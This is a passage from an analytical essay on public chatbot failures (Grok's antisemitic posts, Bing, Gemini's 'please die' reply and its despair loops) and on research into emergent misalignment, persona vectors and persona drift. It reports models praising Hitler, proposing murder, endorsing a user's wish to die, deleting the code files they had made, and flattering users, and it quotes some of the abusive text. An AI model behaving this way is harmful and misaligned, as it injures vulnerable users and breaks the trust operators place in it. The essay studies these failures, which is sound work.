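A fairer test would change the model and keep the instructions. If another company's model received the same three lines and the same X posts and stayed civil, something about Grok's model must have contributed to the failure. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers of antisemitic replies per 10,000.

| | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
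|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 500 |
| Another model, if the lines would upset almost any model | 1 | 500 |
| Another model, if Grok's training is part of the cause | 1 | 2 |

xAI's ablations concern only the top row, which is the same whether or not Grok's training was to blame.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Mowshowitz predicted its result: he was "very confident" that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have caused anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But he did not report running the test, and he wrote before xAI named the three lines. His confidence does not fully apply to those lines, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a hostile thread is more dangerous than one to make well-substantiated claims.

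The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. By July 11, the changes to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts shape Grok's political answers. But the *Times* did not test the prompts on other companies' models, and answering a question about taxes is very different from praising Hitler.

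Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports, only the public Grok account went wrong, while the private version in its own tab behaved normally. If both ran on the same model, the instructions and surrounding posts must have made a large difference.

CNN correspondent Hadas Gold asked the paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok whether people should be careful around Jews, and all three answered without hatred. She then told each to take on "an edgy, white nationalist tone" and asked again. Gemini and ChatGPT refused. Grok produced antisemitic tropes at length, after a warning that the subject was sensitive and might trigger them, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. Gold repeated the experiment several times over several days, and by that Sunday Grok 4 no longer responded in the same way.

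This shows that the products differ, but Gold openly asked for bigotry, so the test mainly measured resistance to misuse. Each product also had its own system prompt and filters, and Grok 4 was not the model behind the July 8 posts. The same limits apply to the Anti-Defamation League's January 2026 ranking, in which Grok came last of six models at detecting antisemitism and other extremism (Swindle, 2026, *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*).

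The history of the three lines also gives reason to doubt that they caused the failure on their own. xAI called them deprecated, which normally means retired, so Grok had presumably run with them before without praising Hitler. Something else must have been different in July. It could have been the new line about politically incorrect claims, or another change to the prompt, since a user whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that xAI had just removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. The model itself could also have changed. Messing thought a shift in training was more likely than a single line of the system prompt, although he too was speaking before xAI's explanation. Mowshowitz considered fine-tuning the natural assumption and raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

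Later events do not settle the question. On July 15 xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and there seems to have been no second wave of Hitler posts, which suggests that this instruction alone was not enough to cause them. But by then xAI had introduced a new model, removed the old code and begun filtering replies, and any of these changes could have prevented a repeat.

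The test would be harder to run properly today. A tester would need the complete input that Grok received, including the posts in each thread, and many newer models have probably been trained on accounts of the episode. Online material about the episode affected Grok 4 within days of its release. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison. The company added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. That failure depended heavily on the product's search tool, without which Grok could not have found the meme.

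The test can show whether Grok's model was worse than its rivals, but not whether any of the models is good enough. If the others failed too, they could all share the same weakness, because companies use broadly similar methods and train on much of the same text.

On the available evidence, the instructions very probably triggered the July failure and the model probably contributed, so the second premise is partly true.

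### What xAI wanted

xAI had clearly wanted to move Grok to the right, but there is no good evidence that it wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler. It deleted the MechaHitler posts, shut down Grok's text replies and apologised. The commentator James Medlock joked that Grok's behaviour looked like success at alignment, "given Elon's posts". Goedecke calls the episode a failure "of degree, not of kind", since Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, but not that much more.

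Even if a company wanted such posts, a chatbot that produced them would not count as aligned, because the company's wish would not be legitimate. The failure would then lie mainly with the company, and better training methods would only make the product better at spreading hatred. Members of Congress raised this possibility in their letter when they asked whether xAI plans versions of Grok in which antisemitism would be "a feature rather than a bug".

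### Whether an aligned model should withstand a careless instruction

If the July instructions were merely careless, it is debatable how much a good model should have done to resist them.

There are good reasons for a model to follow its operator. Companies need to set the tone of their products, and some need a model to do things that would be inappropriate elsewhere, such as quoting slurs for content moderation. A model that overrides instructions whenever it judges them unwise is harder to predict and correct, and its judgement could be wrong. The *Times* found that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination after xAI changed the prompt, and xAI could reasonably see this as a defect. On this view, the blame for what happened in July belongs to whoever released the update without enough testing. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the published line, saying that even on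 the most generous reading, xAI should have tested it first.

However, an operator's words are only a guide to what the operator wants. xAI complained that the three lines made Grok ignore its core values, so the company evidently expected Grok to keep those values while following the lines. A new employee told to be engaging and match the customer's tone would not praise Hitler to a customer who had just done so. Careless instructions are also very common, because many businesses write system prompts and few test every sentence. Messing compared relying on a system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape, and said he would instead prevent it in the later stages of training.

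Grok probably understood what xAI wanted, although a misunderstanding is possible and would make the failure one of reliability. A model that can explain an antisemitic meme has almost certainly learned that most companies do not want their products to repeat it. In Gold's experiment, Grok 4 recognised the danger and went ahead anyway, although she had explicitly asked for the tone.

The argument that a model should resist its instructions is stronger when the harm is severe and the instructions do not ask for it. An operator with legitimate aims loses almost nothing if a model refuses to praise Hitler, and the model can still follow instructions about tone, politics and style. By this measure, the July failure counts more heavily against the model than the May one, because the instructions that xAI blamed for July did not mention Jews or Hitler. In May, someone had apparently told Grok to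 talk about "white genocide", and it did so in the wrong places.

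## Why the failures take the form of a character

When Bing and Grok failed, they wrote fluent text in a recognisable voice, whereas a broken program usually stops or produces gibberish. Bing's replies were sulky and resentful, and Grok called itself by the name of a video game character. If the models already contained such voices, that would help explain how a few lines of instructions or an argument about cinema times could bring them out.

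### One model, many characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a detailed account of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting it to several earlier writers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by all sorts of real people and fictional characters, which requires learning how each of them tends to talk, think and feel. Marks and colleagues call these personas. Later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the usual speaker and refines its traits, but it does not erase the rest. According to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose view *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises, developers have not defined the assistant coherently, and patterns from the training data fill the gaps.

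The pretraining text might explain why Bing's character was wounded and resentful. Marks and colleagues point out that the model learns that the assistant is an AI, and that many AIs in fiction, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models. Models also write as if the assistant had human feelings. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did. Bing's chatbot had a secret name, confidential rules and critics in the press, which would suit a story about a machine with a grievance. Nobody has tested this explanation on Bing's model, but Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

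A simple formula helps to work out what the hypothesis predicts. Let c be the text so far, k a persona and y a possible reply:

P(y | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · P(y | k, c)

P(k | c) is the weight of persona k in context c, and P(y | k, c) is the chance that this persona would write y. Once the model has written y, that text becomes part of the context, and the weights shift towards the personas that were more likely to write it. Suppose the assistant has a weight of 0.999 and a resentful character has 0.001, and that the resentful character is 2,000 times as likely as the assistant to write a particular sulky sentence. After one such sentence, the resentful character's weight is about two thirds. After a second, it is above 99.9%.

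So failures should be coherent in tone, because the model adopts a persona's whole manner, and they should persist, because each hostile reply makes a hostile speaker more likely. Small changes should also be able to trigger them, such as a few words in the context that are much more typical of one persona than of another, or a modest amount of training on text that a good assistant would not write.

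Coherence and persistence are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a model that only imitated the style of the preceding text would show them too. The hypothesis also predicts that training a model in one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in fresh conversations about something else. This prediction is more distinctive, because those conversations contain no bad text for the model to imitate.

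### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered such an effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the version of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested that AI should enslave humans. In an exchange quoted by Mew in *EXPERT REACTION*, a user complained about their husband and the model proposed having him killed.

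The 20% rate depends a lot on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. Most answers to both sets were still fine, so the training had made the bad characters more likely to appear but not dominant.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect, as the persona hypothesis would predict. Someone who slips a security flaw into a customer's program is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes the same flaw for a security class is only doing what the teacher asked. But the contrast does not appear in every model. When Nadaf repeated the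 comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0%, the opposite of the expected pattern.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that broad misalignment can arise without training on code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and every field produced broad misalignment. After learning bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the bad character was already in the model, because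 a score contains very little information about how a villain talks. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

### Finding the characters inside the model

If personas exist in a model before the bad training, they should leave traces in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. Wang and colleagues looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction in the space of possible activations. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then steered the model with each one by adding its direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote.

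Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment of the retrained versions. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four openly available models. After bad training, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time. Steering with a single feature had a larger effect than the training. In a version of Gemma 3 27B that had received no bad training, steering with a feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" raised the rate to 62%. Subtracting a different feature from the retrained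 versions of Gemma 2 reduced their rate to about 1%. Only a fifth of the features they had picked out as promising caused any misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, starts from a trait instead of a retrained model. The method needs only a description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model writes some replies that show the trait and some that do not, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Chen's team did this for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector brought the trait out and subtracting it suppressed the trait, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Marks and colleagues emphasize the team's finding that system prompts, examples in a conversation and training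 data all shift a model along the same vectors. A prompt and a training run could therefore bring out the same character.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not built to counter sycophancy. The best of these roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Sycophancy thus seems to depend partly on what sort of character the model is playing. But the steering strength had to be tuned for each task, and the experiment did not establish whether the models kept their general abilities.

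Nadaf tried to show that the structure exists before the bad training starts. He had an unmodified model process the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. When he removed the directions corresponding to these differences throughout bad training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result from adding the directions is more convincing, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, which left it nothing to generalise from. Nadaf's starting model had already been through assistant training, so his experiment cannot show that the structure dates from pretraining.

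Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. After Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the retraining had mostly suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model had learned.

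### Is it really one character?

The simplest version of the hypothesis, in which bad training swaps the assistant for a single villain, is hard to reconcile with some later results. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, security and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. When shown one of its own very harmful answers next to an alternative, the insecure-code version picked its own only 14% of the time. These versions could be playing a villain who sincerely believes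 he is a good assistant, but the hypothesis did not predict such a character.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had four families of models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and all four families became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. However, training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and caused most of the loss of consistency, so much of the damage was not due to harmful content.

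The content of the bad data is not enough by itself to make a model misaligned either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated their harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on these pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did. Someone who favors the persona explanation could reply that a story about a villain is not evidence that the assistant is one. Models may also simply learn more readily from text phrased by another model.

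### Drift away from the assistant

The experiments so far involve deliberately bad training or direct interference with a model's activations, neither of which occurs in ordinary use. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, come closer. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the activations. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's default character minus the average for the roles. A model's position on it indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual self. Much of the axis seems to exist before assistant training, since shifting a base model's activations along it made the model write more like a therapist or consultant.

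The team then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. When the subject was coding or writing, the models stayed close to the assistant character. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, all three models drifted well away from it, even though the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them. In one example, Llama gradually began presenting itself as a distressed user's special companion and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

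Drift made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave the model various roles at the start of conversations, then made a harmful request. The correlation between the model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The role the model drifted towards also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

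These models resemble System B in the earlier example, which was safe in most conversations and dangerous in a recognisable few. An average over traffic that was mostly coding and editing would hide the difference. This is laboratory support for premise 3 of the argument from rare failures, though the conversations were simulated and the models were well below the most capable of the time.

Lu and colleagues prevented much of the harm by capping, which stops the activations from falling below a set level on the axis. On 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the team replayed the worst conversations with capping, the models stayed supportive but encouraged users to seek contact with other people.

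One of their findings counts against persistence. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Practical questions could even return the model to its usual character. After Qwen had played an insider-trading broker and then answered a series of requests for explanations, it refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport. *ContextEcho* (2026) found something similar in long coding sessions with 23 models. Drift was common, though some models hardly drifted at all. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it the right kind of answer restored its usual manner. A bad character may therefore last mainly because the user keeps talking to the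 model about the same thing.

### How well the public episodes fit

None of these experiments reproduces any of the four public episodes. Betley's team, Wang's team, and Costa and Vicente all worked with GPT-4o, a model from one of those episodes, but they made it misbehave by training it on insecure code or wrong answers. Wang's team also accidentally found something closer to a public failure. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse requests sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Further training on harmless text written by people made this worse.

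Bing is the best fit, especially in its conversation with Kevin Roose. He asked the chatbot about its feelings and its hidden side, the sort of conversation that caused drift in Lu's models, and the character that emerged was vivid and hard to get rid of. The character in the *Avatar* quarrel was as coherent and persistent, but the quarrel began with a practical request for cinema times, which doesn't fit. The user's patient corrections should also have pulled the model back towards the assistant. Perhaps Bing's weak fine-tuning had left it with a less established assistant character to return to.

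Grok's July posts had a consistent voice, and changes to a few lines of its instructions helped to bring it out. The hypothesis also helps explain how the instructions xAI blamed could lead Grok to praise Hitler without mentioning him. A character who is blunt, enjoys offending people and matches the tone of an extremist thread is closer to an internet troll than to an assistant, and some trolls praise Hitler. Simon McCallum, a computer scientist whom Mew quotes, goes further and blames Musk's attempts to retrain Grok to give "non woke" answers. That would make July a public case of emergent misalignment, but nobody has shown that xAI retrained the model in a way that could have caused it. The May replies about "white genocide" fit the hypothesis badly, because Grok inserted the topic into unrelated answers without taking on any particular character.

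Gemini's message to the student was hostile throughout, as the hypothesis predicts. But Gemini sent it while helping with homework, which should have kept the model close to the assistant persona, and one message cannot show whether the hostile character would have lasted.

GPT-4o's flattery was consistent and followed a change in training, and Chen's team found a vector for sycophancy, among other traits. But the hypothesis adds little here, because training on what users like can teach flattery directly, whether or not the model already contained a flattering character.

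### A thin character and a hidden self

Calling the assistant a mask can imply two separate claims. One is that small changes in context or training can replace the assistant character with another. The other is that the model has a true self with its own goals, which plays the assistant when that is useful and could stop. Connor Leahy's image of a smiling mask suggests the second.

Marks and colleagues call the second claim the shoggoth view, after the alien creature that stands for the model in a well-known cartoon. They call the opposite extreme, in which the network only runs characters and has no goals of its own, the operating-system view. One possibility in between is that training a model to keep users engaged gives it a simple mechanism for switching to whichever persona holds a user's attention, even if none of the personas has that aim.

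The argument from rare failures depends only on the helpful character being weakly held. A system whose helpful character breaks down in certain conversations is less reliably aligned, whatever is behind that character.

The experiments test this first claim directly, because they try to change the model's behaviour and measure how far it moves. They are nearly useless for testing the second. They would bring out a different character if the model is only a collection of characters, but a hidden self playing the assistant could presumably play a villain as well, so the results would look the same.

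The reversals also make it hard to call the villain the model's real character. If training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had exposed GPT-4o's true nature, then training on 120 examples of secure code would have exposed the opposite nature a little later. The characters that researchers found also varied. When Lu and colleagues pushed their models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of work experience, while Gemma tended to present itself as something nonhuman. In Vetter's experiments, one feature made Gemma 2 declare that the whole world should worship it, and another made it lecture about the proper roles of men and women.

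Confessions are poor evidence too. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left the model to name the goal. It wrote "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have given Claude a real wish to make paperclips. The model supplied the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have. Bing's list of destructive fantasies came after a similar invitation from Roose.

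Evidence of a hidden self would be goals that stay the same from one character to the next, or that appear when no character is speaking. Marks and colleagues describe two observations that bear on this. In one, they left out the usual chat formatting when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, and the model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. This counts against a strong hidden agent, which would have no obvious reason to disappear along with the formatting.

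In the other test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless question about dice, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually showed no preference over many versions of the test. So some preference does affect what the model writes in someone else's words, but it is the same preference the assistant has. This makes it more likely that the assistant's traits have spread to the rest of the model than that they conceal something with different goals.

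## What one abusive reply shows: Gemini in 2024

The Gemini episode was a single 60-word message. It is the hard case for the third premise, that the failures reveal tendencies that don't show up in average harm rates, because one message is so little evidence of a tendency.

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework while his sister sat next to him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* dates the episode to November 13, 2024. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*, Gemini answered normally until around 20 questions in, when the user asked about children raised by their grandparents and the challenges elderly adults face. The reply began, "This is for you, human. You and only you." It called him a waste of time and resources, a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended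 with "Please die. Please."

Reddy told CBS News that the message "seemed very direct" and scared him for more than a day. His sister worried about what it could have done to someone who was alone and considering self-harm.

The evidence is better than for most of Bing's failures. A Reddit post linked to the conversation on Google's own site, so anyone could read what came before the message, and Google accepted that Gemini had written it. Some readers still suspected a hidden instruction because the last prompt contains the stray word "Listen", but there are more mundane explanations. HotHardware's *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student 'You're A Burden, Please Die'* took the confusing prompt for homework that Reddy had put straight into the chat. A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die."*, suggests that he accidentally copied extra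 text from an online test's web page. A button that reads a question aloud might well be labelled "Listen". The post also presents Reddy as cheating and Gemini's response as appropriate. Even if he was cheating, he wanted answers, so on the scale of user involvement this is still an ordinary request.

Google gave two explanations, which suggest different kinds of failure. It told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses and that this was an example. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes a statement on X in which Google wrote that the message appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". Nonsensical responses could occur in any conversation, like the scattered failures of the hypothetical System A. A failure specific to one conversation suggests that something in it triggered the reply, as in the unusual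 conversations where System B is abusive half the time. Google published nothing that would show which explanation is correct.

Reddit users asked Gemini itself what had caused the abusive reply, and its answer suggested a temporary glitch. That answer is no better than anyone else's guess, because a model in a new conversation has no record of how an earlier reply was produced.

### Gemini's despair in 2025

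In the summer of 2025 Gemini became known for insulting itself. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini called itself a fool that nobody could trust anymore, then deleted the code files it had created.

The best-known case came in July. A Reddit user had left Gemini to fix a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code, and came back to a long log, which PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* recounts. Gemini first wrote that it hoped its latest change would work. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". After four more it declared itself defeated, but it then made over 20 further attempts, during which it called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". In its final report it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and all possible and impossible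 universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and the company had already shipped updates to address it, according to Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*. That figure is not very reassuring for a product this popular, because a rate below 1% could still mean thousands of cases in every million uses.

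A loop explains the 86 repetitions well enough, since each one makes the next more likely, but it doesn't explain why the repeated text was despairing. Gemini's output had turned despairing long before the loop began, and it could as easily have got stuck repeating a line of code.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, looked for the despair in nine models from several companies. They gave each model a task, such as a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected its answers over several turns. Another model rated 4,000 responses from each for frustration, from 0 to 10. When the rejections went on for eight turns, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or more in over 70% of conversations, while every model from other companies did so in less than 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became self-critical, though it stayed coherent.

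To find which stage of training caused the behaviour, the team gave the base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the same partly written answers to continue. When the opening was neutral, finished Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of its continuations and base Gemma in 2%, while finished Qwen and OLMo never did. Later training had evidently made Gemma less stable, whereas it had made Qwen and OLMo more stable. The problem was also easy to fix. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm answer in each of 280 pairs, and the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%.

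So at least in Gemma, training produced a tendency to despair, and one kind of pressure reliably brings it out. Google does not let outsiders examine Gemini in the same way, but the resemblance between the two models' behavior suggests that "bug" is a good description only of the repetition, not of the despair.

It is much less clear that the 2024 message had a similar source. Both texts list ever larger things, up to the universe, but angry writing often does this. The 2024 message attacked the student rather than Gemini itself, and nothing in the accounts of the transcript suggests that he had been rejecting Gemini's answers.

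### Whether a fluent insult can be noise

Chance enters a reply one token at a time. If a reply y to an input x consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, its probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Almost every exact reply is very improbable. The message to Reddy has roughly 70 tokens. Even if Gemini had given each of them an 80% chance when its turn came, the whole string would have had a probability of about 1 in 6 million, and so would a harmless paragraph of the same length about grandparents. The elicitation probability therefore adds up all the replies that show the behaviour:

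q(x) = Σ P(y | x), over every reply y that shows the behaviour

In this case the sum includes the probability of every other reply that tells the student to die. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a single reply either shows the behaviour or does not, whereas q(x) is continuous. One can estimate q(x) by sending the same input many times and counting the share of replies that show the behaviour.

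Bad luck alone cannot explain the message. If each of its 70 tokens had been a separate 1-in-100 accident, the message would have had a probability of 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, and no realistic amount of traffic would have produced it. At most, the opening was an accident. Once the reply had begun in that vein, Gemini must have given high probabilities to words that continued it.

The text is coherent and clearly addresses its reader, so "non-sensical" is the wrong word for it, although its appearance may still have been a fluke. Its fluency alone is weak evidence against the model, because almost any large model can continue a cruel message that somebody else has started. It matters more how readily a model starts such a message and whether it corrects itself. The message has ten sentences, so Gemini had nine chances after the first to apologise or return to the homework. A model with a firmly held assistant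 persona should be likely to take one of them.

### Random and systematic error

Statisticians divide error into two parts. Bias is the part that remains when one averages over many attempts, and variance is the scatter of the attempts around their average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess":

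error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues put the same questions to the same model many times, usually at least 30. They measured its error-incoherence, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same wrong answer and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one. The tests covered science and general knowledge, coding, and multiple-choice questions about risky behaviour such as resisting shutdown. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less consistent on the hardest. The researchers concluded that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

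This seems to offer a test of whether the Gemini message was noise, but it does not work well for rare abuse. Suppose an abusive reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, which is the target. On an input with elicitation probability q, the average score is q, so the squared bias is q². The variance is q(1 − q) and the total error is q. The error-incoherence is then

q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

A failure that happens once in 10,000 tries comes out as 99.99% variance, whether the reply is gibberish or a carefully worded threat. The measure only restates that the failure is rare on that input. System B's unusual conversations would score 50%, which does set them apart from System A's, but anyone who could calculate that figure would already know q. (Hägele and colleagues did not apply their ratio to abuse, and for open-ended safety questions they reported only how much the answers varied.)

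The pseudonymous writer RobertM made a related complaint in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition, but that this doesn't rule out the model coherently pursuing goals contrary to people's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as extremely coherent. RobertM also thought the paper emphasised its results selectively, since coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most experiments.

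Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the model in RobertM's example would be much better to have, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to stay consistent across copies or over time. This is a reasonable point about an AI system that needs many steps to carry out a plan, but it offers little reassurance about an insult, which does all its harm in one reply.

The researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word. They had measured whether errors agree across separate samples, not whether errors within one transcript agree with each other. The difference matters for the Gemini message. Its sentences are completely consistent with each other, but nobody outside Google knows whether a second attempt at the same conversation would have produced a similar message.

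### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a failure has probability e in each of n independent replies. All n replies are good with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a million, this chance is 0.1% over 1,000 replies, 63% over a million and 95% over three million.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. At the usual 95% level, this is the rate that would produce no failures in n replies only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives e very close to 3/n.

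| Replies tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A developer could therefore test 100,000 replies, find nothing wrong, and still have a chatbot that sends 30,000 abusive replies in its first billion. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000.

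A single known failure does not establish how often such failures happen either. If Gemini had written a billion replies by November 2024 and this was the only one of its kind, the upper end of the 95% range for the rate would be about 5.6 in a billion. But other cases may have gone unpublished. If only one recipient in 100 made such a message public, there would have been around 100 such messages. Google has not released a count.

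The bound also applies only to the average over the replies the developer tested. If System B's unusual conversations make up one in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. The clean record would be accurate about the average but would not show how the system responds to the worst input.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Testing billions of replies is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Jones and colleagues do this by studying how quickly risk rises among the worst queries in a test. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps.

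1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand queries of the kind that the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each one.
3. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line. The score that only one query in n should reach is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

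The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. One, the Gumbel distribution, makes log S(ψ) approximately linear at the top end.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and the worst has a probability of 1 in a million. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies −log q by 0.75, from 18.4 to 13.8. If the line holds, each further tenfold step multiplies it by the same factor, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a −log q of about 7.8. That is a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400, more than 400 times that of the worst query in the test.

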